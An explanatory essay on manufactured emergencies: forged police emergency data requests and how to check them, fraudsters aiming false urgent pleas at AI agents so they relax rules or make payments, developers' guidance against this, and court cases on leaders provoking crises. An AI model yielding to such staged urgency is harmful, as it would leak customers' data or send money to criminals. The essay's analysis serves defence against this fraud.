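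There is even less direct evidence on time pressure. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an interview study in which the researchers concluded that the effect of time pressure at work on security behaviour depends on the workplace, the user and the task. Interviews can help explain why people skip precautions, but not how many more people do so when hurried. None of these studies varied only the deadline in a message. An organisation would be unwise to rely on staff noticing that they are under pressure, whereas a rule that requires a check on every large or sensitive request works even if nobody is suspicious.

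### Fake emergency data requests

Police in the United States normally need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to obtain a customer's data from a phone or internet company. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for emergencies, which the federal appeals judge Elrod (2017) quoted in *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services*. A company may, but does not have to, release customer records to a government body if it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious physical injury and that disclosure cannot wait. A request under this exception is called an *emergency data request*.

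Criminals imitate emergency data requests because no judge has to sign one. Kodex, which sells identity checks for such requests, describes the method in its guide *Fraudulent emergency data requests*. The criminal takes over or buys a police email account, then writes to a company about an imminent suicide, kidnapping or shooting. If the company believes the request, the criminal may have a customer's name, home address, phone number and connection records within hours. The cybersecurity news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024) explained that someone might die if the reviewer delays, but complying might give a customer's details to a criminal. The United States has about 18,000 police organisations, as Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) noted, so no reviewer can know them all.

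On 4 November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were increasingly advertising stolen government email accounts for this purpose. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) lists several examples:

- In August 2023 a criminal offered to teach people how to submit their own requests for $100.
- In December 2023 criminals sent requests stating that somebody would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately.
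- In March 2024 a criminal posted photos of a request to PayPal, which cited a child trafficking investigation and gave a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it.

KrebsOnSecurity reported that one seller charged $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request and promised a full refund for failures. A refusal therefore costs the buyer nothing and the seller only the fee, so sellers can keep trying companies until one complies.

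According to Kodex, Apple, Meta and Discord released data in 2021 in response to forged requests from members of two hacking groups, several of them teenagers. Bloomberg reported that criminals used data from such requests to break into accounts and to extort women and minors, according to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In 2025 a federal court in Brooklyn sentenced two members of a group called ViLE to 27 and 25 months in prison for conspiracy to commit computer intrusion and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*. The group collected people's personal details and threatened to publish them unless they paid. A Homeland Security official said that the men had also faked life-threatening situations to get around criminal procedure. When the department announced the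 charges, it said that one of the men had used a stolen Bangladeshi police account to write to a social media company. He accused a user of "child extortion" and of threatening Bangladeshi officials, and the company gave him the user's address, email address and phone number. He used the same account to send a similar request to an online gaming company, whose employees detected the fraud.

In 2023, a man posed as a police detective in emails and phone calls to Verizon and obtained a woman's address and phone logs, according to court records described in 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Phone Data to Armed Stalker Who Posed as Cop*. His disguise was weak, since he wrote from a ProtonMail address, a private email service that anyone can use. He later drove to where he believed she lived, armed with a knife. Kodex counts this as a fake emergency request. But the woman's lawsuit, as the broadcaster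 KION reported it, describes a forged search warrant and an invented link to a homicide, so the man may have relied less on the emergency exception than on a fake court document.

Confirming a police officer's identity does not show that the emergency is real. In the case before Elrod, a genuine detective in Louisiana contacted Verizon at 3 p.m. about a house fire that the residents had put out that morning. He said he needed to know where a suspect had been that day, not where the suspect was at the time. On the company's form he ticked "yes" to a danger of death or serious injury, and wrote that someone had set the house on fire with victims inside. Verizon sent several days of records at about 4:15 p.m. A state judge later ruled that no emergency had justified obtaining them without a warrant. In the 2000s, FBI agents had also obtained phone records with "exigent letters" that cited emergencies,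 often when there were none.

The suspect sued Verizon and lost because the appeals court held that the company had relied in good faith on the detective's written statement. The ruling gives companies a reason to answer quickly in a real emergency, but it weakens their motive to question a doubtful one. The detective's request itself gave Verizon reason to doubt the urgency, since a request about where someone has already been can usually wait for a warrant. Kodex notes that the law on complying with entirely fake requests is still unsettled, because plaintiffs argue that a company does not act in good faith if it overlooks missing verification steps.

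### How many requests are fake

Verizon received 35,001 emergency requests from law enforcement in the first half of 2026, according to its *United States Transparency Report* (2026). That is an average of about eight an hour, and a fifth of all law enforcement demands. The number has barely changed since the second half of 2021, when it was 35,726, even though total demands have risen by half. The totals therefore show no surge of fake requests, although a few hundred would hardly be visible in them.

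KrebsOnSecurity wrote in 2024 that Verizon had provided records for about 90 percent of requests. Kodex repeats the figure as though it applied to emergency requests alone, but Verizon's published refusal rate covers demands of every kind. In the 2026 figures, Verizon released nothing in response to about 6 percent of all demands, 7 percent of subpoenas, and 14 percent of warrants and orders. The refused subpoenas, warrants and orders alone make up at least 6 percent of all demands, allowing for rounding, which suggests that Verizon refused very few emergency requests.

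Other companies refuse most emergency requests. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their traffic, received 44 in the second half of 2025 and produced data for 7 percent of them, according to its *Transparency Report*. It produced data for none of the 48 it received in the previous half-year. AI developers have received few so far. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows 10 in the second half of 2025, one of which led to disclosure, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported none for the second half of 2025. These rates don't show which company checks best, because a phone company can often help to find a missing person, while Cloudflare may hold nothing useful. Companies also refuse genuine requests that are badly drafted or sent to the wrong place.

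The closest thing to a fraud rate comes from Kodex, which told KrebsOnSecurity that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed over a year, about 30 percent, had failed a second-level check. This probably overstates fraud, because a real officer can fail a check through missing paperwork, and Kodex profits from concern about fakes. But it could also understate fraud, since a criminal with a good enough stolen account might pass. There is also no reason to think that the requests sent through Kodex resemble the 35,001 that Verizon received.

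### When a call-back is worth its cost

A *call-back* means setting the message aside and contacting the supposed sender by another route. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 urgent payment requests are fraudulent and that each successful fraud costs $200,000. Paying without a check then loses 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000 per request on average. Suppose also that a call-back takes $10 of staff time and exposes every fraud. If d is what the delay costs a genuine request, in dollars, the call is worth making when

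1,000 > 10 + 0.995d,

because 99.5 percent of requests are genuine and suffer the delay. The call-back therefore pays unless the delay costs a genuine request more than about $995. Few companies lose that much by paying an invoice 15 minutes late. If only 1 request in 1,000 were fraudulent, the limit would fall to about $190. At 1 in 20,000, the call would not be worth making even if delay cost nothing.

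A fraudster can change the clerk's estimate of d, the cost of delay, but not the cost of a phone call to check. A message that a deal will collapse at five o'clock is an attempt to make d seem too high to justify the call. An organisation should therefore estimate d in advance from its own payment records, rather than rely on the person who wants the money. It can then list the few kinds of payment for which a short delay really is expensive and arrange a faster check for those.

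The calculation also depends on the call exposing the fraud. If it caught only half of the frauds, the limit on d would fall to about $492. If the clerk dials a number given in the message, the fraudster answers, and the company has spent $10 on a call that makes it more confident in a false request. The Arup employee's video call failed for this reason. The FBI recommends that companies with doubts contact both the sender and the originating authority, but contacting the sender is little use when a criminal controls the sender's account. Dataminr's *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* advises calling the police department's official, publicly listed number. For a supplier or a chief executive, the clerk should use a number that the company had on record before the request arrived.

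Checking the email more carefully is a weak test of an urgent demand. A genuine police address proves only that the sender has access to the account. The FBI suggests looking for doctored logos and signatures, and for legal codes that do not match the country of origin, such as American statutes in a foreign request. These checks take little time and catch careless forgers, but a criminal who has bought a real subpoena to copy will pass some of them.

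Kodex tries to complete most of the check before any emergency occurs. It verifies officers when they register and rates them on their history of valid requests, so a first-time requester gets more scrutiny than one with a long record. It also lets companies share what they learn, so a criminal caught by one company cannot simply move on to the next. But criminals sell access to Kodex accounts too, as Dataminr's title indicates. Matt Donahue, who founded Kodex, told KrebsOnSecurity that registering with a police email address does not by itself allow a user to send requests. He also warned of a slower fraud, in which an impostor first asks a company to freeze an account, which seems harmless, and returns days or weeks later to ask for the money. By then the company is used to dealing with him, and a reviewer can mistakenly trust him because of his earlier requests.

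Delay can itself cost lives in a data request. Verizon's examples of genuine emergencies include kidnappings, hostage situations, bomb threats and searches for missing children. Let p be the share of requests that are fake, h the chance that answering a fake one leads to serious harm, and m the chance that delaying a genuine one does. If the check catches every fake, checking first is safer when

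ph > (1 − p)m.

If 30 percent of requests were fake, checking first would be safer as long as m was below about 43 percent of h. If 1 percent were fake, m would have to be below about 1 percent of h. Nobody publishes reliable figures for h or m, and m varies widely. It may be high when a hostage's phone battery is about to die. In the Louisiana arson case it was close to zero, because the fire had been out for more than eight hours.

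A company can shorten the delay by having one employee phone the police department while another prepares the data. It can also send the data to the department's control room, using published contact details, rather than to the address the request came from, so that a criminal using a stolen account doesn't receive it. Cloudflare asks officers for more information about the emergency, typically releases only basic subscriber details, and asks for the proper legal papers when time permits. If somebody might die during even a two-minute call, a company can release the minimum and phone the department immediately afterwards. If the department never made the request, the company can warn the customer while the warning might still help, as it might have helped the woman whose stalker drove to find her.

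### AI systems as targets

Companies now let AI agents read email, answer customers and handle payments, so a fraudster may direct a false emergency at an agent. Developers train these agents to be helpful, and a plea that somebody will die without the agent's help may lead it to relax a rule. The agent also often sees only what the claimant has written, so it can't verify the emergency unless the company gives it a separate way to check.

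*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to treat appeals to special authority or urgency with scepticism, and often as a reason to report a concern. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved. It should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irreversible. Claude should also point people to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever life is at risk, even if a business using the model has restricted what it may discuss. Claude does not have to verify the emergency first, because such advice may save a life and does little harm if the claim is false.

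OpenAI's approach depends mainly on where an instruction comes from. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a *chain of command*, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. By default, text in a web page, an attachment or the output of a tool has no authority. A model that finds an urgent payment order in an email should therefore treat it as information about the email's contents, however grave the emergency it describes. In a 2026 explanation of the chain of command, OpenAI added that agents should carefully control their real-world effects when they fill in details for themselves.

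Ranking instructions by source stops a stranger from gaining authority by claiming an emergency. It does less about a user who is entitled to give instructions but lies about the reason for them, as the Louisiana case illustrates among humans. It also offers little protection against someone who has taken over a user's account, because their instructions carry the account's authority no matter who is typing. Anthropic's approach covers more of these cases, but it depends on the model's judgement of how much scepticism is appropriate. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists the handling of claimed authority as an unresolved question.

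Developers have begun to measure whether models follow these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules, which cover conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty and style. An average across so many rules is a poor measure of how models handle claimed emergencies. A more direct test would give a model pairs of requests that were identical except for the alleged emergency, and would make some of the emergencies genuine. It would have to count both wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal, since an agent that refused every urgent request would never be defrauded but would fail to help the kidnapped child.

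To check a demand, an AI agent could look up the supplier's number and send a query within seconds, at any hour, for far less than the $10 in the example. The company has to give the agent a directory of contacts that outsiders cannot edit and make it wait for the answer before paying.

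## Proving that a government created its own crisis

A phone call can disprove an invented kidnapping, but when a government provokes a foreign enemy into attacking, the attack is real. An investigator has to trace the crisis to its cause and show that the government wanted it. South Korean courts have recently attempted both. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, to 23 years in prison for sending drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, to create a pretext for martial law.

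### From the drone flights to martial law

Martial law puts soldiers in charge of some civilian government work. 박 (2026) explained in *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* that Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare it in wartime or a comparable national emergency. North Korea gave the South some real cause for complaint in 2024 by flying thousands of balloons carrying rubbish across the border.

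In October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets (Michigan Public, *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, 2026). The North published photographs of a crashed drone and said the flights warranted retaliation. Kim Yong-hyun, the South's defence minister, issued a vague denial, and his ministry then refused to confirm or deny the flights. In November, President Yoon told a press conference that the North's claims were not worth answering (Shin, *Former President Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years*, 2026). Prosecutors later alleged that the South had sent more than ten drones in October and November. Tension rose sharply, but there was no armed clash.

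Yoon declared martial law anyway, late on 3 December. In a televised address he called liberal lawmakers "anti-state" forces who sympathised with North Korea. He complained mainly that the opposition had impeached senior officials and cut his budget. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to overturn the declaration. Martial law lasted about six hours.

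The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The German broadcaster DW reported that the judges found he had declared martial law to paralyse the National Assembly. Dutch Caribbean News, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reported that they rejected the prosecution's claim that he had planned a long-term dictatorship.

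In a separate trial, another panel of the same court found on 12 June 2026 that Yoon had earlier tried to create the emergency he needed, and sentenced him and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years each. Yeo In-hyung, who had headed the military's counterintelligence command, received 15 years. The commander of the drone unit, Kim Yong-dae, received a suspended sentence of three years.

### How the judges inferred purpose

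Judge Perry could reject the government's claim in *Illinois v. Trump* without deciding whether officials had acted in bad faith. But the judges in Seoul had to decide what Yoon intended, because a drone flight meant to deter North Korea looks the same from the ground as one meant to provoke it.

The court relied heavily on how poorly the drone flights fitted their official justification. Yoon said they were a response to North Korean balloons, but the defence minister had ordered flights when no balloons were coming, according to Choi (2026), in *The reason former President Yoon received the heavy sentence*. The court reasoned that a response to balloons would not explain such strong measures during a lull, and concluded that the orders were meant to make a physical reaction from the North more likely. It also thought the balloon threat had clearly weakened by then, according to Financial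 News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026).

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers repeatedly opposed the operation, but the minister kept ordering it to go ahead. The court thought the Joint Chiefs had suspected his motives and stalled, and that without their reluctance there might have been more flights and possibly an armed conflict.

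The timing of the flights suggested a motive. The court found that Yoon, his defence minister and Yeo had been discussing martial law since September 2024, the month before the flights. Yoon had spoken about emergency powers at a presidential safe house as early as 2023.

The inference that there was a plan to provoke North Korea is persuasive because such a plan would explain all of these facts, while the balloon explanation accounts for neither the flights during the lull nor the earlier talks. Each fact alone could still have an innocent explanation. A minister may believe that deterrence works best when it is continuous, and may overrule generals he considers timid. A president can discuss martial law without planning to cause a war.

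Investigators also had notes from Yeo's phone, which *내란특검, '평양 무인기 尹' 2심도 징역 30년 구형* (최, 2026) described as major evidence in the special prosecutor's investigation. The notes, which began in October 2024, called for striking targets that would force the North to respond, named Pyongyang and the North's nuclear sites, and considered how to keep a low-level drone conflict going. One line read, "The enemy must conduct a strategic military provocation," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon, ex-military officials indicted for allegedly provoking North to justify martial law*. Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team for Insurrection and Treason Files Additional Charges Against Yoon* (2025) reported that a November entry listed people to arrest, including Lee Jae-myung, then the opposition leader and now president.

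The notes are strong evidence of what Yeo was thinking, but only indirect evidence about Yoon. One reads, in Korea JoongAng Daily's translation, "we must create instability or seize the opportunity when it arises". This covers both manufacturing an emergency and waiting for one, so it doesn't show by itself which the group chose. The drone flights make it more likely that the group chose to manufacture one. The June court treated Yeo as a fairly passive participant who followed the others' orders, but prosecutors argued on appeal that he had played a central role.

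Investigators deciphered a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a former military intelligence commander, and said it showed that preparations for martial law began in October 2023. The court excluded evidence related to the notebook and convicted without it.

Prosecutors brought the most serious charge, benefiting the enemy, against Yoon, the defence minister and Yeo because all three allegedly knew that the flights were meant to prepare for martial law. They did not bring it against the drone commander, who ran the operation, because they could not show that he knew this. They charged none of the Joint Chiefs' staff. A government can therefore manufacture an emergency through an ordinary chain of command in which most people believe the official explanation, so questioning those who carried out the orders may reveal nothing about the motive.

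### What the defence answered

Yoon's lawyers argued that the flights were legitimate self-defence against the balloons, had nothing to do with martial law, and had harmed no military interest. In a statement quoted in JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president* (2026), they called the alleged link to martial law speculative and said that prosecuting a military response to North Korea was a gift to the North. *South Korea's Yoon gets 30 years for sending drones north* (Vaid, 2026) reported that they also denied Yoon had ordered the flights or approved them later. The court that ruled in June found that his defence minister had planned and led the operation and that Yoon had approved it from the start.

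The absence of any clash was one of the better points in Yoon's favour. He declared martial law without a North Korean attack to cite, and justified it mainly by his quarrel with the National Assembly. If he had needed a border crisis as a pretext, why did he go ahead without one? Most likely the provocation failed and he decided not to wait. He may instead have kept the two matters separate, as he says, but the September discussions and Yeo's notes make that hard to accept.

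The drone flights led to no clash and did not produce the emergency that Yoon eventually declared, so they were only an attempt to manufacture one. His declaration rested on an exaggerated emergency, because a hostile legislature is a political problem, not a military one. The June judges gave the defendants no credit for the lack of a clash, reasoning that they had done nothing to bring about North Korea's restraint and had pressed on against their own officers' advice.

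Yoon's supporters also question the investigators' impartiality. The special prosecutor, Cho Eun-suk, is one of three whom President Lee appointed, and Lee's own name was on the arrest list in the phone of Yeo, the counterintelligence chief. That gave the government a motive to find guilt, and Yoon's lawyers called the investigation political. But the June court excluded the notebook evidence, and the High Court later overturned some of the June findings. These rulings are some evidence that the judges did not simply adopt the prosecution's case. The change of government also made the investigation possible. If martial law had held, probably no one would have searched Yeo's phone. The chance that an inquiry traces the cause, q in the earlier model of manufacture, therefore depended largely on whether the scheme failed.

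### The crime was harming the military

South Korean prosecutors charged Yoon with abuse of power and benefiting the enemy (also translated in English-language reports as aiding the enemy or general treason), not with manufacturing an emergency. In June, the court ruled that the president and the defence minister have general authority to command the army, but that ordering an unlawful operation is not part of their duties. It found that by giving such orders, the two men had abused their power and made soldiers do work they had no obligation to do.

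The charge of benefiting the enemy covers harming South Korea's military interests or giving an enemy state a military advantage. Prosecutors had considered a graver charge, inducing foreign aggression, which can carry the death penalty. That offence requires collusion with a foreign state, and they found no evidence that Yoon had colluded with North Korea. A leader can secretly provoke an enemy without its cooperation, so a law that requires collusion doesn't cover the most practical way to induce an attack.

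The prosecution therefore had to show that the flights had damaged the armed forces. The court that ruled in June said the operation had wasted military resources, increased the danger of armed conflict and leaked secrets when a drone came down in North Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026) reported that the court also blamed the operation for exposing military equipment and prompting the North to strengthen its readiness.

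On 4 December the High Court agreed with the June court that Yoon had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, and it called the plan to trigger provocations "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). But it took a narrower view of harm, holding that a person benefits the enemy only if military interests are actually harmed, and that a heightened risk of a clash was not enough. The judges also found insufficient proof that the defendants had meant to leak secrets such as the drones' flight paths.

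张 and 孙 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年*, that the High Court upheld the conviction for benefiting the enemy but acquitted on part of what the first court had found. The High Court still held that the operation had damaged the country's military interests in several ways, so 박's headline goes too far in suggesting that it found no such harm at all.

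The shorter sentence had other causes. The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026) attributed the reduction to the court treating the two charges as one offence. When a single act breaks two laws in South Korea, the judge sentences under the heavier one. The High Court also left the illegality of martial law to the insurrection case. It took into account Yoon's seven-year sentence for obstructing officials, which the Supreme Court had upheld in July (Kapoor, 2026, *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*). The defence minister also received 23 years, Yeo ten, and the drone commander two and a half, suspended for four years.

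Suppose a president sends a drone that gives away no secrets, and the enemy ignores it. On the High Court's narrower reading, he might not have benefited the enemy, even if the evidence clearly showed that he wanted a war scare. Abuse of power might still apply, but that offence concerns the soldiers who received the orders. Neither charge directly addresses his attempt to deceive the public about why he needed emergency powers.

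Yoon and the special prosecutor each have seven days, until 11 December, to appeal to the Supreme Court, although 박 found no confirmation on the day of the ruling that either would. The Supreme Court mainly reviews points of law, and the meaning of military harm is an obvious one to raise. Defendants sentenced to ten years or more may also argue that the lower court made a grave mistake of fact. The High Court is due to rule on the insurrection case in January 2027.

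### Four ways to obtain a crisis

Besides provoking opponents, governments and armies have staged attacks on themselves, invented incidents, and exploited events whose origin remains in dispute. Each of these methods leaves different evidence.

The railway explosion near Mukden, now Shenyang in north-eastern China, is a well-documented staged attack. On 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, set off a small charge beside the track, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. By the time a League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton reported in October 1932, Japan had already set up a puppet state in Manchuria. The commission found that Japan's military operations on the night of the explosion were not legitimate self-defence, but it did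 not identify who had laid the explosives. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal found in 1948 that Japanese officers had planned the incident, and Hanaya Tadashi, one of the conspirators, published his own account in 1956.

An invented incident leaves less evidence than a staged attack, which needs explosives, people to plant them and usually a false culprit, and so produces witnesses and physical traces. On the evening of 22 September 1972, gunmen supposedly fired on the convoy of Juan Ponce Enrile, the Philippine defence secretary, who was unhurt. President Ferdinand Marcos wrote in his diary that the ambush made martial law a necessity, and he announced it the next day. When Enrile joined the revolt against Marcos in February 1986, he said the ambush had been faked. In a memoir published in 2012, he insisted it had been real.

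Enrile had a motive for both versions, since he was trying to discredit Marcos in 1986 and defending his own reputation in 2012. The documents from 1972 are more useful. Marcos's martial law proclamation is dated 21 September, the day before the ambush, although accounts differ on when he signed it. On 13 September the opposition senator Benigno Aquino had told the Senate about a military plan to take control of the Manila area. This strongly suggests that Marcos had decided on martial law before the ambush. It doesn't prove that the ambush was fake, because Marcos could have benefited from a genuine attack even if he had already made up his mind.

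The Reichstag fire shows how a government can exploit an event even when no one has settled who caused it. On 27 February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, fire gutted the German parliament building. Police found Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, inside, and he confessed. A German court convicted him in December 1933 and acquitted four other communists. The day after the fire, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and the police arrested thousands of Hitler's opponents. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945.

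Many people assumed that the Nazis had set the Reichstag fire. The German researcher Fritz Tobias argued in a series of articles from 1959 and a book in 1962 that van der Lubbe had acted alone, and most historians came to agree. Benjamin Carter Hett reopened the argument in *Burning the Reichstag* (2014). In a sworn statement from 1955, which became public in 2019, a former Nazi stormtrooper said he had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag when it was already burning. The question is still not settled, but we can judge the decree without an answer, because a fire in one building could not justify twelve years without civil liberties.

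| Method | Case | What happened | How far the origin is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging an attack | Mukden, 1931 | A real but trivial explosion, blamed on Chinese troops | Partly in 1932, by a tribunal in 1948, by a participant in 1956 |
| Provoking an opponent | South Korea, 2024 | Real drone flights, with no attack in response | By courts in June and December 2026, with a further appeal open |
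| Inventing an incident | Philippines, 1972 | A reported ambush that left its target unhurt | Enrile confessed in 1986 and retracted in 2012 |
| Exploiting an event of disputed origin | Berlin, 1933 | A real fire | Historians still disagree |

The first South Korean verdict came about 20 months after the flights, whereas the Tokyo tribunal ruled 17 years after the Mukden explosion. Prosecutors in Seoul had working courts, surviving phones, and a main defendant who had lost office within five months of declaring martial law. In Japan and the Philippines, the strongest admissions came only when the regime had collapsed or was about to collapse.

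### Telling manufacture from opportunism

Investigators in these cases looked for plans that predated the event, irregular orders, and powers unrelated to the danger. Governments that exploit a crisis they did not create can leave similar evidence, so it helps to test each sign against real crises that people wrongly accused governments of creating.

Plans are easily misread as proof that a government created a crisis. In October 1940 Arthur McCollum, a US naval intelligence officer, wrote a memorandum proposing eight ways to put pressure on Japan. He added that if they led Japan to commit an overt act of war, so much the better. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor fourteen months later, and writers who believe that President Franklin Roosevelt engineered the attack have treated the memorandum as proof. The memorandum does resemble Yeo's notes, but there is no record that Roosevelt read it, and in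 1946 a congressional committee found no evidence that he or his senior ministers had provoked Japan to get a declaration of war. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) attributes the missed warnings to the mass of irrelevant and contradictory information around them.

A planning document is weak evidence that a government provoked a crisis unless investigators can link it to someone with the power to order the provocation and to the orders that carried it out. The Seoul court found that Yeo had discussed martial law with the president and the defence minister, and the drones flew to a place named in his notes in the month the notes began. Investigators have never established a comparable link between McCollum's memo and a decision by Roosevelt to bring about the attack on Pearl Harbor.

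Lists of people to arrest are even weaker evidence. After the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities suspended 2,745 judges within about a day. Johannes Hahn, a European commissioner, said it looked as if somebody had prepared the lists in advance, and some of President Erdoğan's critics concluded that he had staged the coup. But soldiers had bombed the parliament, about 250 people had died, and no good evidence has emerged that the government organised the attempt. Lists prepared in advance show only that a government was ready to use a crisis, so the names in Yeo's phone would prove little without his notes about making the North respond.

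Irregular orders can show that someone wanted the crisis badly enough to bypass the people who would have prevented it. In 1931 the army's leaders in Tokyo sent a general to Manchuria to restrain the Kwantung Army, but the conspirators set off their explosion before he could deliver the message. The South Korean minister overruled the Joint Chiefs, which is less suspicious because a minister is entitled to overrule a general. Secrecy is also common in legitimate covert operations, so Seoul's refusal to confirm the flights is weak evidence of motive. An overruled objection is stronger evidence when, as in Seoul, the officers objected that the operation did not fit its stated aim or the minister had no good military answer.

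A gap between the powers claimed and the danger is usually easy to find, because the claimant has to announce the powers. Yoon said he was protecting South Korea from North Korean communist forces, then sent soldiers to the National Assembly. In his impeachment case, he said he had meant martial law only as a "warning signal", which the Constitutional Court rejected as a legitimate ground (Verfassungsblog, 2026). If his aim was to warn domestic opponents, there was no military emergency to justify martial law. Such a gap is good evidence of abuse, but it does not show who caused the crisis. Hitler's decree went far beyond anything the Reichstag fire required, whether or not van der Lubbe acted alone.

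Even before anyone knows what caused a crisis, a court can strike down emergency powers that do not address the danger, because such powers are unjustified whether the emergency is manufactured or real. Only criminal punishment for creating the crisis has to wait for proof of purpose.

### How suspicious to be at the start

The weight of these signs depends partly on how often leaders create crises. Political scientists have found mixed evidence for a related idea, *diversionary conflict*, in which a leader starts or escalates a foreign conflict to gain support at home.

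*The President and the Political Use of Force* (Ostrom and Job, 1986) found that domestic politics, including the president's popularity, influenced American presidents' use of force between 1949 and 1976 more than conditions abroad did. Studies covering more countries have found less evidence that domestic politics drives leaders into conflict. *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* (Leeds and Davis, 1997) found no consistent link between political weakness at home and starting disputes in 18 industrial democracies from 1952 to 1988. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) covered leaders worldwide from 1919 to 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis.

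The kind of risk a leader faces may matter. In their later book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans argued that leaders who expect to lose an election gain little from fighting, while those who fear prison, exile or death have more reason to gamble on war. Case studies have also cast doubt on some famous examples of diversionary war. *The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) found little evidence that domestic unrest drove Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 or Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974.

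These studies are only a rough guide to manufactured emergencies. They mostly count open disputes and uses of force, so they may miss a covert provocation that the other side ignores. Foreign governments may also avoid confrontation when they see that a rival would welcome a fight, in which case the rival's motive would not show up in counts of conflicts. Leaders who want popularity are also not necessarily seeking emergency powers. The research still suggests that political weakness alone is poor evidence that a leader staged a crisis, since most weak leaders do not start one.

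A sign of manufacture proves little if it also appears in many genuine crises. Suppose that governments manufactured 1 in 100 of the crises that reach a reviewer, and that arrest lists turn up in 80 percent of manufactured crises and 20 percent of genuine ones. Among 10,000 crises, 80 manufactured and 1,980 genuine ones would then involve a list, so finding one would raise the probability that a crisis was manufactured from 1 percent to only about 4 percent.

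Now suppose the reviewer finds an order that makes little sense unless its author wanted an attack, and that such orders turn up in 80 percent of manufactured crises but only 1 percent of genuine ones. The probability that the crisis was manufactured rises to about 45 percent, which would justify a full investigation but not a conviction. Adding the arrest list would raise it to about 76 percent if the two signs were independent. They may not be, because a leader determined to use emergency powers might both prepare lists and give reckless orders without wanting a war. Prosecutors should therefore look for evidence from separate sources, such as a commander's private notes, objections from officers who did not know the plan, and flight records that can be compared with the dates the balloons came.

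## Judging a state that contributed to its own emergency

The judges in Seoul had to establish what Yoon wanted, but an international court can reject a state's plea of necessity without proof of motive, because the non-contribution rule bars the plea if the state helped cause the emergency. Read literally, the rule covers both a government that provoked an attack and one that merely borrowed too much. For two decades, international tribunals have disagreed about how large the contribution must be and whether the state must be to blame for it, mostly in cases about Argentina's 2001 financial collapse.

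### The conditions for pleading necessity

The rule is part of Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only commended them to governments, but courts generally treat Article 25 as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and accept it as binding. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) contains the articles, with the Commission's commentary and extracts from cases that applied them.

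One of the commentary's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground outside British territorial waters in March 1967. Its oil threatened the English coast. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn what was left. Britain offered no legal justification and no country protested. A state that wanted to justify such an act under Article 25 would have to meet five conditions:

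1. The act protects an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The interest can be economic or environmental, and need not be the state's survival. The evidence reasonably available at the time must establish the peril, so a mere fear is not enough.
2. The act is the only way to protect that interest. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient.
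3. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights it infringes, or of the international community.
4. The obligation does not itself exclude necessity, as some treaties on the conduct of war do.
5. The state has not contributed to the situation of necessity.

A separate article rules out the plea of necessity for breaches of the most fundamental norms, such as the prohibitions of genocide and aggression. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has held that a state must meet all the conditions for the plea and is not the sole judge of whether it has. In *Martin v. Mott*, by contrast, the American president was the sole judge of whether an emergency existed.

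The "only way" condition is hard to apply to an economic crisis, because a government can nearly always choose another policy. In 2010 a committee reviewing the energy company Enron's award against Argentina imagined a state choosing between a measure that breaks international law, with a 90 percent chance of being 90 percent effective, and a lawful one with a 50 percent chance of being 60 percent effective. The committee did not decide whether the lawful measure would count as an alternative and so defeat the plea.

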